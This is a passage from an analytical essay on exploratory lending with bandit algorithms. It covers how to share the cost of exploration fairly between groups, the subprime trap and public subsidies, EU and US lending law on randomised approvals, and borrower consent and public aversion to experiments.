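If either group gains nothing, this sum is minus infinity, which rules out the cheapest method. Nash proved that only this solution meets four conditions: it leaves no available gain unused, treats groups in identical positions alike, does not depend on the units of measurement, and stays the same if an unchosen option is removed.

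The paper's formulas give the following long-run losses for the two-group example, as multiples of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Under the bargaining solution, group B does about a quarter of the testing and total regret rises by 10%. In the 3,000-round simulation, regret rose by 4.7%.

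The solution is less generous to newcomers in the lending example. In this two-group set-up, the better-off group's share of the testing is

½ × (d_A / d_B)²

where d_A and d_B are the costs of one test in each group. With costs of 20 and 64, usual customers would do only 5% of the tests and newcomers the other 95%. The bargaining solution measures each group's gain from where it would be alone, and newcomers alone would have needed about ten times as many tests as usual customers. If they are in that position because the lender has wrongly refused them in the past, the solution builds on the earlier mistake. Baek and Farias accept that unequal access to good options may itself be unfair, but treat it as a separate problem.

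Their "price of fairness" is the share of the groups' total gain that the fairer division gives up. In random simulated problems, the median loss was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. But when one group could use every option and each of the others only two, the median was between 33% and 52%. Their conclusion that fairness sacrifices little of the total gain therefore depends on which options each group can use.

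Sharing the burden of exploration fairly between groups added little to the total regret in Baek and Farias's study of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fitted a model to the records of about 5,700 patients, with doses sorted into low, medium and high. They then calculated how much regret each group would bear in the long run while an algorithm learned which dose suited whom.

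| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

With the lowest total regret, race C bears nine tenths of the cost and gains only 7.6 from sharing information. Bargaining raises its gain to 24.6 and total regret by just 1%. For the age groups, total regret rises by 2% and the shift is smaller. (The paper's text names race B and the over-70s as the groups that bargaining helps, but its table shows that they are race C and the under-70s.)

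Lending differs from this study in two ways. First, a doctor and a patient both want the right dose, so regret measures the patient's loss, while a lender's regret leaves out what a default does to the borrower. Second, every patient gets some dose and the doctor can see the result, but a lender sees no result for an applicant it refuses.

### Earlier borrowers and later ones

Early borrowers also take risks for the benefit of later ones in the same group. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, judge a learning method by an average that gives extra weight to whoever has the worst expected outcome. For expected benefits of 10, 10, 10 and 1, one such average, the harmonic mean, is 3.1, while the ordinary average is 7.75. Stricter averages of this kind unavoidably add to regret, the shortfall from always choosing the best option, and the addition grows with the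 number of options. With ten options, one of these stricter averages roughly triples the lowest achievable regret.

Sarkar and colleagues keep the cost down by first finding one reliably good option and then pairing risky trials with it. They assume that no option is harmful on average, but a loan to newcomers may be. They also judge each person's prospects before the algorithm makes its random choice, so someone with an even chance of a safe or a risky loan counts as half protected, even if they get the risky loan and bear all of its risk.

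### When other applicants help or hurt

One group's presence can make an algorithm treat another group worse, even if nobody competes for the same loans. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an algorithm that gives driving directions. Two bridges lead to the same destination. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority can use either.

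An optimistic algorithm sends the drivers who have a choice over the bridge it knows less about, which is the bottom bridge when the majority is present and the top bridge when the minority is alone. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is slightly faster, and better off if the bottom bridge is faster. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably achieve the better of the two results in both cases.

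The harm is small in absolute terms because it arises only when the bridges are too similar for the algorithm to distinguish in the time available. With a million drivers, the bridges in the example differ by a thousandth of the reward scale, and about 2,500 drivers have a choice between them. If the algorithm sent them all the wrong way, their combined loss would be 2.5 times that scale. Baek and Farias add that the effect becomes negligible in the long run if the difference between the bridges is fixed.

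A lender could reproduce the example when it chooses between two types of loan for the same person. The example is less relevant to a choice between approval and refusal, because the lender already knows that a refusal earns it zero. In lending, other applicants have a larger effect through the budget for exploration. If one ceiling on defaults covers both groups, ordinary loans to locals let our lender make ten times as many exploratory loans to newcomers as it could under a separate ceiling for newcomers, and ten times as many of those loans default. Whether the locals' presence helps newcomers depends on whether the extra loans help them.

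### Can varied applicants replace exploration?

Raghavan and colleagues also show that an algorithm sometimes does not need to explore on purpose. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that currently looks best, can do nearly as well as any other method, and the harm between groups almost disappears. Their main conditions are:

- Every characteristic of every option varies somewhat at random.
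- A single linear formula relates characteristics to results for everybody.
- The algorithm updates in batches large enough to contain plenty of this variation.
- It sees the result of every option it chooses.

Because of the random variation, even the best-looking choices include many unusual combinations of characteristics. The algorithm can combine their results to work out what would have happened with options it did not choose.

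Lending does not meet the last condition, so varied applicants help only if some score above the approval threshold. Suppose the threshold is 650, and 300 newcomers apply each year with an average score of 560 and a standard deviation of 30. About one in 740 would qualify, so the lender would approve one about every two and a half years. If their scores averaged 620, it would approve about 48 a year and learn something without deliberate exploration, though only about the better-scoring newcomers.

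The assumption of a single formula is also doubtful. If the same record means different things for newcomers and locals, having varied local applicants does not help the lender judge newcomers. Raghavan and colleagues mention an earlier result that allows a separate formula for each option, but that result requires substantial data at the start. Our lender would have to make exploratory loans to newcomers to get that data.

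In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) study a hiring market that is closer to lending. Employers learn a worker's skill only if one of them hires that worker, and they need a separate formula for each group. The groups are equally skilled, and employers share all their records. If the groups are the same size, employers eventually learn to judge both without help. If one group is even slightly smaller, early bad luck often makes its workers look less skilled. Employers then rarely hire from it, so they never discover the mistake.

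A temporary subsidy for hiring from the less-tested group solves this, and the total needed hardly grows with the number of employers. The outlook for lending is probably worse, because an employer in this model must hire someone, while a lender can refuse everyone.

### The subprime trap

A bank can get stuck like this even when it knows that a group is profitable on average. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2026) models a mainstream bank and a more expensive subprime bank. Both know that loans to the minority and the majority earn the same average profit, but the mainstream bank has fewer complete records on the minority, so it overestimates how much the profit on loans to the minority varies.

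This matters because of a risk limit called Value-at-Risk. The bank must keep the chance of losing more than a set amount in any one period below, say, 5%. If profits follow a normal distribution, it can lend to both groups only if

μ_W + μ_B − 1.645 × √(σ_W² + σ_B²) ≥ −L

where μ_W and μ_B are the average profits on the majority and the minority, σ_W and σ_B are their standard deviations, and L is the largest acceptable loss.

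Suppose each group brings in an average of 1 million, L is 2 million, and the majority's standard deviation is 1 million, while the bank believes the minority's is 3 million. The left-hand side is −3.2 million, so the bank lends only to the majority. If the minority's true figure is 1.5 million, the left-hand side is actually −1.0 million and lending to both would be safe. The bank doesn't discover this because it makes no loans to the minority. The subprime bank can stay within the same kind of limit because higher interest raises its average profit. With no competition for these borrowers, it charges the highest rate they will accept.

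Bouyamourn and Tolbert motivate the model with 431,551 American mortgage applications from 2024. Lenders refused 58% of Black applicants with missing income data and 26% of those with complete data. For White applicants, the rates were 23% and 10%. But only 2.3% of Black applicants lacked income data, so on these figures missing incomes explain less than one percentage point of the overall gap of about 17 points between Black and White refusal rates. The comparison also doesn't adjust for credit scores, so it is weak evidence that the trap exists.

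The trap also depends on each bank seeing only the results of its own loans. If the subprime bank reported repayments to a credit bureau, the mainstream bank could learn from them, although the higher interest rate would make them an imperfect guide.

### What the subsidy has to cover

A subsidy ends the trap by covering the difference between the bank's feared loss and its limit, which is 1.2 million in the first period of the example. The bank then lends to the minority, sees that profits vary less than it thought, and lowers its estimate. Once the estimate falls below about 2.2 million, the bank can stay within its limit without the subsidy. Competition then removes the extra interest that the subprime bank charges.

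Bouyamourn and Tolbert call the subsidy modest, but their proof shows only that it ends, not how soon or how much it costs. If the bank gives its old estimate as much weight as ten periods of results, the subsidy in the example would last about 16 periods and cost 7.4 million. Over the same time, the bank would earn an average of 16 million from the minority, so the public would be paying it to make profitable loans.

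A guarantee is far cheaper, and the paper proves that any guarantee keeping the bank within its limit would also work. Suppose the government covers only losses beyond 2 million in a period. If the minority's true standard deviation is 1.5 million, the guarantee costs about 8,000 a period on average, or roughly 130,000 over the 16 periods. The cost is low because the bank has greatly overestimated the risk that the government covers.

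The proof has a gap because it assumes that the bank could safely lend to either group alone, but the subsidy ends only if the bank can safely lend to both at once. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1.79 million, the bank would pass the test for each group separately but fail it for the two together, and it would need a small subsidy forever.

The subsidy also has to be tied to loans for people with incomplete files. In an extension of the model, the mainstream bank lends to minority applicants with complete files and still refuses those with incomplete ones, which Bouyamourn and Tolbert call skimming. A subsidy for lending to the minority in general could therefore go entirely to people with complete files.

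### If the group really is riskier

Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model assumes that both groups are creditworthy enough for the mainstream bank and that the bank knows their average profit. This excludes the case that should worry a lender most, in which the minority is not creditworthy enough. If the minority's true standard deviation were 2.5 million, the bank would learn this correctly and still need a subsidy of about 0.4 million every period. That subsidy would no longer pay for information, though it might be defensible as redistribution.

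A lower average profit is a bigger problem. Allowing for unknown or unequal averages changes the result, though the mathematics may be straightforward, as Bouyamourn and Tolbert say in the 2025 version of their paper. Our lender would want about 18,000 from the public to cover its expected loss on 451 exploratory loans to newcomers. If newcomers' true default rate is 12%, the lender keeps that money and also profits from the loans. If the true rate is 25%, the public has paid to confirm that the lender was right to refuse newcomers, and about 113 people have defaulted.

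Coots and colleagues' audit of an American lender suggests that this possibility is realistic. Any subsidy for exploration therefore needs a limit on the number of loans or the total payment, so that it ends even if the results are bad.

Bouyamourn and Tolbert suggest adapting two existing American policies, but they present no data on whether banks learned anything from either. The Federal Housing Administration insures lenders against losses on certain mortgages, and the Community Reinvestment Act gives banks credit with regulators for serving low- and moderate-income areas. Blattner and Nelson used extra loans that banks made because of the Act as a natural experiment, but they do not show that the banks changed their own thresholds as a result.

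### Who should pay

Suppose 25% of the 451 newcomers default and the lender loses about 33,800. The lender also has 10,000 ordinary loans, of which 8% default. The table shows what each possible payer would have to contribute to cover the whole loss.

| Payer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Newcomers who repay | 100 extra from each of 338 people, doubling what the lender earns on a repaid loan |
| Ordinary borrowers who repay | 3.70 extra from each of 9,200 people |
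| Shareholders | About 8% of the 440,000 profit on ordinary loans |
| The public | 75 for each exploratory loan |

Charging the newcomers is easiest for the lender, and the South African lender did this through its high interest rate. But it makes people with few alternatives pay for information that mostly benefits others, and a higher price may itself cause some defaults. If the true default rate turned out to be 12%, the doubled margin would earn the lender 104 per loan instead of 16.

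Sharing the work between lenders could make this worse. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (2024) considers parties that pool their data. If they minimise the total cost without requiring everyone to benefit, the party that can collect a given type of data most cheaply collects all of it. Among lenders, that could be the one with the highest interest rates, and its borrowers would then pay for what the other lenders learned.

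Ordinary borrowers would barely notice paying 3.70 each, but they would get little in return. A competitor that did no exploratory lending could offer them a slightly lower price.

It makes sense for shareholders to pay for the trial if the lender keeps the benefit of what it learns. Suppose the group's default rate is equally likely to be 12% or 25%. The trial then costs an average of 13,300. With 300 newcomers applying each year, it brings in an expected 2,400 a year in later profit, so it pays for itself in about five and a half years. That is a long wait if competitors can see the successful borrowers' credit records and offer them a better rate. This competition helps borrowers escape the subprime trap, but it also gives a lender less reason to pay for the first loans.

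The best argument for public money is that much of the benefit of exploratory lending goes to later applicants and other lenders. If the public pays, it should also get the results. A guarantee for a fixed number of loans, on condition that the lender publishes how they performed, would be better than an open-ended subsidy to a lender that keeps its data private.

All of these arrangements reimburse the lender, but even a guarantee that repays the lender in full could leave the borrower with a default on file. If the harm to each defaulter is worth 300, as in the earlier example, the 113 borrowers who default lose another 33,900, about as much as the lender. The subprime trap model leaves out this harm because it assumes that applicants prefer any loan below a maximum interest rate to no loan at all.

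## What lending law allows

The law may forbid exploratory loans even if somebody else covers the lender's losses. Suppose a lender picks a group its model is unsure about, such as recent immigrants, and randomly approves 2% of the applicants from that group whom it would normally refuse. Under the law in early December 2026, a European lender could do this only with applicants who were likely to repay. An American lender could take more risk but would have less freedom in how it defined the group.

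The small percentage makes little legal difference, because the main rules apply to each loan, but it does limit what the lender learns. If our lender refuses 300 newcomers a year, 2% is six loans a year, and it would take about 75 years to make the 451 loans it needs.

### Europe: credit only where repayment is likely

Article 18 of the European Union's consumer credit directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires a lender to assess an applicant's creditworthiness before lending, using accurate information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The lender may lend only if the result indicates that the borrower's obligations are "likely to be met in the manner required" by the agreement. The 2008 directive that this one replaces also required an assessment, but did not expressly forbid lending to people who failed it.

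The new directive therefore rules out exploratory loans to people the lender expects to default. Random loans to the people Monedo would have refused based on its scorecard would break this rule, since most of those borrowers apparently defaulted. The Nigerian lender's policy of automatically approving applicants, whatever their score, would also break it, even though borrowers repaid most of the loans.

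An unlawful exploratory loan would also leave evidence, because Article 18 requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used. A borrower who defaulted might therefore be able to show that the lender had expected the default. The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, at the start of the directive as published by the Council of the EU suggest remedies that countries could offer, including compensation and a reduction in the cost of the loan. The lender cannot cancel the loan later on the grounds that it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information.

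The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. But each country must pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and many governments were late. The European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states, according to CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its law. Where a government has not finished, lenders generally still follow the older national rules. Germany's new law took effect on 20 November and covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later credit, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*, so a lender there cannot avoid the rules by keeping its exploratory loans small.

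### How much room "likely" leaves

The directive does not give a percentage for "likely". If it means more likely than not, the lender has plenty of room to explore. Our lender needs 85.7% of its borrowers to repay to break even, so it refuses newcomers, whose estimated chance of repaying is 80%. That refusal is a commercial decision, and newcomers could still be likely to repay in the legal sense. The recitals also let the lender refuse someone who passes the assessment, so it could lend to 2% of those who pass and turn away the rest.

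A stricter meaning would leave less room, and the lender's treatment of uncertainty would then matter. Rosa and Karl both have an estimated 80% chance of repaying, but the 95% interval runs from 69% to 91% for Rosa, the newcomer, and only from 77.5% to 82.5% for Karl. The table shows who would qualify under different readings of the word.

| Minimum chance of repaying | Using the best estimate | Using the low end of the interval | Using the high end |
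|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both | Both | Both |
| 75% | Both | Karl only | Both |
| 85% | Neither | Neither | Rosa only |

An optimistic bandit algorithm uses the upper end of the estimate, shown in the last column. This is hard to reconcile with Article 18, because a high upper end shows only that repayment might be likely, while the assessment has to indicate that it is. The most natural reading of Article 18 is that lenders should use the best estimate. A court could instead favour the low end, since the assessment must serve the consumer's interest and prevent irresponsible lending. Under either reading, an applicant whose estimate is uncertain can qualify if the evidence still indicates that repayment is likely, but uncertainty cannot make up for a low estimate.

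The South African trial would be a borderline case. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the exploratory loans, which would meet a 50% standard but not a 75% one. The words "in the manner required" also make the test harder to pass, because someone who repays six months late has not repaid as agreed.

The lender cannot rely only on the record of 50 past loans to newcomers, because the recitals call for it to check each consumer individually. Article 18 also forbids lenders to base the assessment exclusively on credit history. This may help Rosa, because a steady salary and low rent could show that she is likely to repay even if she has never borrowed in the country. The lender should therefore collect that information before it considers a random draw. Some of the people it is unsure about would then qualify for an ordinary loan.

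Two other articles affect how the lender could run the draw. Article 17 forbids granting credit unless the consumer has requested it and explicitly agreed to it, so the lender could not send money to people it refused last year, or give someone a smaller loan than they asked for without their agreement. Article 6 forbids discrimination by nationality, place of residence or any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as ethnic origin, but allows different conditions if objective criteria justify them. A short credit file is easier to defend as an objective criterion than a foreign passport. Article 6 could also be a problem for a lender that simply refuses newcomers because of their nationality.

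### The AI Act asks for representative data

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases and gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for this class of system as 2 December 2027.

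Because of selective labels, lenders' data do not represent everyone who applies. Article 10 therefore gives lenders a reason to collect better data, but it does not permit loans that the consumer credit directive forbids. A lender could also try to meet the requirement with credit bureau records of loans made elsewhere, or by using a model only for the kinds of applicant it has data on, though this second option could leave newcomers worse off.

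The directive bars lenders from using information on ethnicity, religion or health to assess creditworthiness. The AI Act, however, allows some use of such data to detect bias, and the Omnibus extended the legal basis for this, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A lender might therefore be able to check whether its model is less accurate for an ethnic minority, but it could not use an applicant's ethnicity to decide whether to lend.

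### The United States: who may enter the draw

The main American law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. ECOA does not bar loans that are unlikely to be repaid. Other federal rules require lenders to consider a borrower's ability to repay for mortgages and credit cards, but personal loans have no general equivalent of Article 18.

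ECOA restricts how a lender chooses its borrowers. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the forbidden grounds: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having used certain consumer rights. The prohibition covers every aspect of a credit transaction, which would include an experiment. A lender that opened its draw only to Black applicants would be treating people differently by race, and a White applicant it left out could bring a claim.

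A commercial lender is safer defining an uncertain group by length of credit history than by country of origin. A draw open only to people from certain countries would select by national origin, while one open to anyone with less than two years of American credit history would not explicitly do so. The second draw would include a 19-year-old from Ohio as well as a newly arrived engineer from India.

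Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful if it had an unjustified harmful effect on a protected group. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain how such a claim works. The applicant identifies a policy that does disproportionate harm, and the lender argues that it has a legitimate business need for it. The applicant can still win by showing that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

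An applicant could have used the effects test to support exploratory lending, by challenging a threshold that shut out most newcomers and proposing a small trial as part of the alternative. Applicants could also have used the test against a draw that mainly benefited one group, though a lender could have defended the draw by citing the information it needed.

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the effects test, and it adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026. It argued that ECOA prohibits intentional discrimination but does not authorise claims based only on a policy's effects. Federal courts had accepted such claims since the 1980s, according to Kumar and colleagues. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question under ECOA, but it has allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

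The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging it in court but did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes the case, and a later update from Consumer Finance Monitor gives 12 January 2027 as the last filing deadline. If a lender designs a trial around the new rule, the law could therefore change again before the trial's loans come due.

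The rule also means that encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging everyone else, though Regulation B still forbids statements that discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic. A lender could advertise to Nigerian immigrants, as long as it judged their applications by the same rules as everyone else's. If some of them scored above the threshold, the lender would gain repayment data on the group without making exploratory loans.

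### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA contains an exception that seems to fit exploratory lending closely. A company may run a special purpose credit program to meet "special social needs". It must have a written plan that states whom the program is meant to help and how it will lend to them. These must be people who would probably not get the credit, or would get it on worse terms, under the company's usual standards.

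Before the 2026 rule, such a program could require participants to share a characteristic that ECOA normally bars lenders from considering, including race. If the program met the other conditions, a bank could have written a plan to lend to members of an ethnic minority whom it usually refused. It would still have had to show that the program met a social need and did not just collect data for the bank's model.

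Companies can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex in this way. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, under stricter conditions. The restrictions also cover programs that a company participates in but does not run. In a separate notice, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission*, the CFPB withdrew its 2020 guidance on how companies could set up these programs. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical account from a consumer law group, concludes that the rule practically eliminates company programs meant to widen access to credit for historically underserved groups.

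This is too strong a description of exploratory lending, because a company that selects people by the length of their credit file does not need the exception. The change matters more where the uncertainty is specific to a protected group. If a short file means something different for an immigrant than for a local teenager, a draw based on file length will mix the two groups, and the lender will need more loans to learn about either.

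The CFPB left the rules for government and non-profit programs unchanged. A non-profit lender serving an economically disadvantaged group could still run a more targeted trial and publish the results, but commercial lenders could not then use race or national origin in their own approval rules.

American regulators have also supervised a lender's experiments directly. In 2017, the CFPB gave Upstart, which now trains its model on loans made elsewhere, a letter saying the bureau did not intend to take enforcement action over the company's use of unconventional data. In return, Upstart had to report how it approved loans, how it limited risks to consumers and how it widened access to credit. According to Kumar and colleagues, senators argued that such letters should not provide immunity from ECOA, and campaigners pointed out that the bureau had not tried to reproduce Upstart's own fairness analysis.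 A regulator could ask for similar reports on a random draw, and for the default rate among exploratory borrowers.

### Explaining a refusal that involved chance

In the 2% proposal, 98% of the refused applicants in the uncertain group lose the draw. Regulation B requires the lender to notify them of the refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. The reasons must be the main ones that actually led to the refusal. The lender cannot state only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

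For most of these applicants, the main reason for refusal is whatever put them below the threshold. The official sample notice lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience", and leaves a space for other reasons. Either phrase could be accurate for a newcomer who lost the draw, because the draw was only an extra chance and the lender would otherwise have refused them for that reason.

This would not work for a lender that randomly refuses people who would normally qualify, as the bank in Manila may have done. If the applicant's file was good enough for a loan, the real reason for the refusal was chance, and blaming the file would be false. The same problem arises to a lesser degree if the lender approves half of the people in the draw, because losing the draw then looks much more like a main reason for refusal than it does when only one person in fifty wins.

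The cautious approach is to give the applicant both reasons, for example that their credit history was too short for the usual approval rule and that they were not selected in a random trial for people with short histories. Lee and colleagues warn that customers may not accept random selection as fair, because people's views of a random procedure depend partly on how familiar it is.

Article 18 gives European applicants further rights when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess them. They are entitled to a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and they can ask for a person to review the decision. It would be hard to explain the decision honestly without mentioning the draw. Reviews could also bias the experiment, because if staff approve the most persuasive of the people who lost the draw, the borrowers are no longer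 a random sample. A similar problem arose in South Africa, where staff often overrode the program. The lender could reduce the problem by recording which loans came from the draw and which from a review.

### Similar applicants, different answers

Lee and colleagues argue that random decisions can carry more legal risk than an ordinary prediction model. If a lender randomly approves one of two applicants with the same income, debts and credit history and refuses the other, it breaks the principle of individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar treatment. Lee and colleagues see the greatest risk where decisions have serious consequences, where consistent treatment of individuals is crucial, or where there are too few decisions for the learning to bring benefits in time. Lending can meet all three conditions.

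Lee and colleagues also argue that random decisions complicate how regulators check for discrimination. American fair lending law has traditionally focused on the information used in a decision. Under a random rule, applicants with identical information can get different answers, so the inputs no longer explain the result. In Europe, a claim may depend on finding a comparable person whom the lender treated better without justification, and a random draw produces many such people. They conclude that lending by random draw could violate European non-discrimination law, but leave a full legal analysis to others.

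The argument is weaker against the 2% proposal than against random decisions in general. Neither ECOA nor Article 6 imposes a general duty to give similar applicants the same answer. They forbid different treatment on particular grounds, which don't include a random number. Lee and colleagues' own example of an unacceptable decision is refusing a loan to somebody the model expects to repay. A draw held only among people the lender would otherwise refuse doesn't add any refusals.

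The main risk is that the lender can't prove the draw was random. If a Black applicant loses the draw and a White applicant with the same file wins, it looks like discrimination until the lender shows that a computer chose at random and nobody interfered. The lender should therefore keep a record of who was in the draw, each person's chance of selection and how the program picked the winners. Even a fair draw can look suspicious when it has few winners. If half the people in the draw are women and the lender makes six loans, there is about a 3% chance that all six will go to people of the same sex.

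### Is choosing by uncertainty choosing by group?

A lender could give more of its exploratory loans to the people it is least sure about. Lee and colleagues argue that this differs from affirmative action, which favours members of a minority because they belong to it. The lender selects people because it is uncertain about them, so a White applicant with an unusually thin file gets the same chance as a Black applicant with an equally thin one. That distinction matters a great deal under ECOA, because the length of a credit file is not a protected characteristic.

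But a neutral rule can still favor one group over another. Suppose our lender refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 have short files and 700 have long ones. Immigrants make up 240 of those with short files and 70 of those with long ones. If the lender then lends to 2% of those with short files, it makes six loans, and a refused immigrant is about nine times as likely to get one as a refused local. Someone like Karl, who has a long file, has no chance, although he is as likely to repay as Rosa.

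Without the effects test, this imbalance alone is unlikely to violate Regulation B. In Europe, the lender might have to justify it by objective criteria. The need for data is a plausible justification if the trial is small and ends once the lender has learned what it needs. In both the US and Europe, the lender's motives could matter. If its emails show that it chose short files to approve more people of one nationality, the neutral rule could look like a cover for intentional discrimination.

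The distinction also fails if the lender uses group membership to measure uncertainty. Lee and colleagues want lenders to consider their uncertainty about "each individual and each sub-group". If the sub-group is a race or a nationality, the protected characteristic is part of the decision, even though the lender calls it uncertainty. Our lender has this problem because its uncertainty about Rosa comes only from classing her as a newcomer and looking at the 50 old loans.

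The lender could instead measure uncertainty from credit files alone, but a model that doesn't account for immigration may underestimate its uncertainty about Rosa, in which case the rule would not select her.

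## Consent, disclosure and protection for the borrower

In the Nigerian trial, the lender decided loans at random without giving applicants a say. About three months after applicants installed the app, Björkegren and colleagues asked for their informed consent, but only to a 25-minute phone survey, and paid those who completed it 3,600 naira (about $9.50) in airtime. In South Africa, the lender never told applicants that chance had played a part in its decisions. The Bosnian lender did tell its applicants, and nearly everyone it offered a loan still took it.

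### Does applying for a loan amount to consent?

There is a reasonable case that accepting an exploratory loan is sufficient consent. The borrower asked for the money, saw the price and the due date, and could have declined. Loan officers' hunches already sway marginal applications, and lenders don't warn people about that. Borrowers in Nigeria also seemed content afterwards. Of those surveyed, 94% said they did not regret borrowing, although 23% of borrowers in the sample defaulted at least once. Most defaulters therefore had no regrets either, unless many of the defaults came after the interviews. But the borrowers with the most regrets may have ignored the survey, and this lender's main penalty for default was to refuse further loans.

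The case against is that the borrower doesn't know the lender would normally have refused them. People tend to read an approval as a sign that the lender expects them to repay. Suppose a loan that Rosa, our newcomer, repays is worth 50 to her, and a default would cost her 300. If she assumes she is like the lender's usual customers, 8% of whom default, she expects to gain

0.92 × 50 − 0.08 × 300 = 22

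Based on the lender's estimate of 20%, she would expect to lose 20. She might know that her job is unusually secure and borrow anyway, but she can't weigh that against the lender's estimate unless the lender tells her what it is. The random draw matters less to her decision because it doesn't change her risk, so a notice that mentioned the draw but not the estimate would leave out what she most needs to know.

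According to an IMF article on data-driven lending, people who share personal data for one purpose have not agreed to its use for another. Similarly, someone who applies for a loan has agreed to owe money, but not to be a test case for people like them.

### Whether a refusal is also an experiment

Companies often try out a change with an A/B test, which gives two random groups of customers different versions of a product. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argue that experiments run by AI systems pose risks of their own and need more attention, because they are spreading to services that whole populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They apply three principles familiar from medical research: protecting people's autonomy, minimising their risk and distributing the risk fairly.

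Their argument applies well to credit. An ordinary product test has a start date, an end date and a manager who approved it, so an ethics committee has something to review, but a bandit algorithm can change an applicant's chance of approval every day and go on exploring for years. If it favours people with thin credit files, the risk falls mostly on groups such as recent immigrants and the young. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor adds that technology companies experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine adopted after its scandals. One of Taylor's examples is a programme in which phone companies offered their African customers to firms testing new financial products.

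Defenders of experiments reply that a lender that refuses all newcomers also imposes an untested rule on people who never agreed to it. If 12% of newcomers would default, the other 88% are denied loans they would have repaid.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people judge experiments more harshly than untested rules. They ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist, and participants rated the director's decision from 1 to 5. Printing the checklist on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting it on posters scored 4.35, but assigning patients at random to one or the other scored 2.74. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of people who read about a randomised test complained about a lack of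 consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint, although patients had no more say in the policy than in the test.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think much of this arises because an experiment is objectionable to anyone who objects to either of its options. If 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dessert with dairy is bad for 30% of them and so is one with peanuts, but a random choice between the two is objectionable to 60%. An experiment should therefore be compared with the option each person likes least. In seven of the scenarios, that comparison removed the gap, with average scores of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the least-liked option. The second figure is an estimate, because each participant rated only one option.

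Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate every option. In four scenarios out of five, the experiment still scored lower on average than people's least favourite policy, though 37% of participants ranked it best. Researchers still dispute how widely the effect applies. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes a later project that found the effect only when it repeated an earlier study exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the project's other studies changed too many details at once to reveal much.

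People may also be more willing to run an experiment than to call it moral. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways to encourage low-income households to replace old fridges. In one group, 39% judged a randomised comparison the most moral option, but 72% of another group chose it when their decision could affect 200 real households, as did 67% of 75 welfare officials and charity staff. Participants could later earn money by predicting the results, which may have made the information more attractive.

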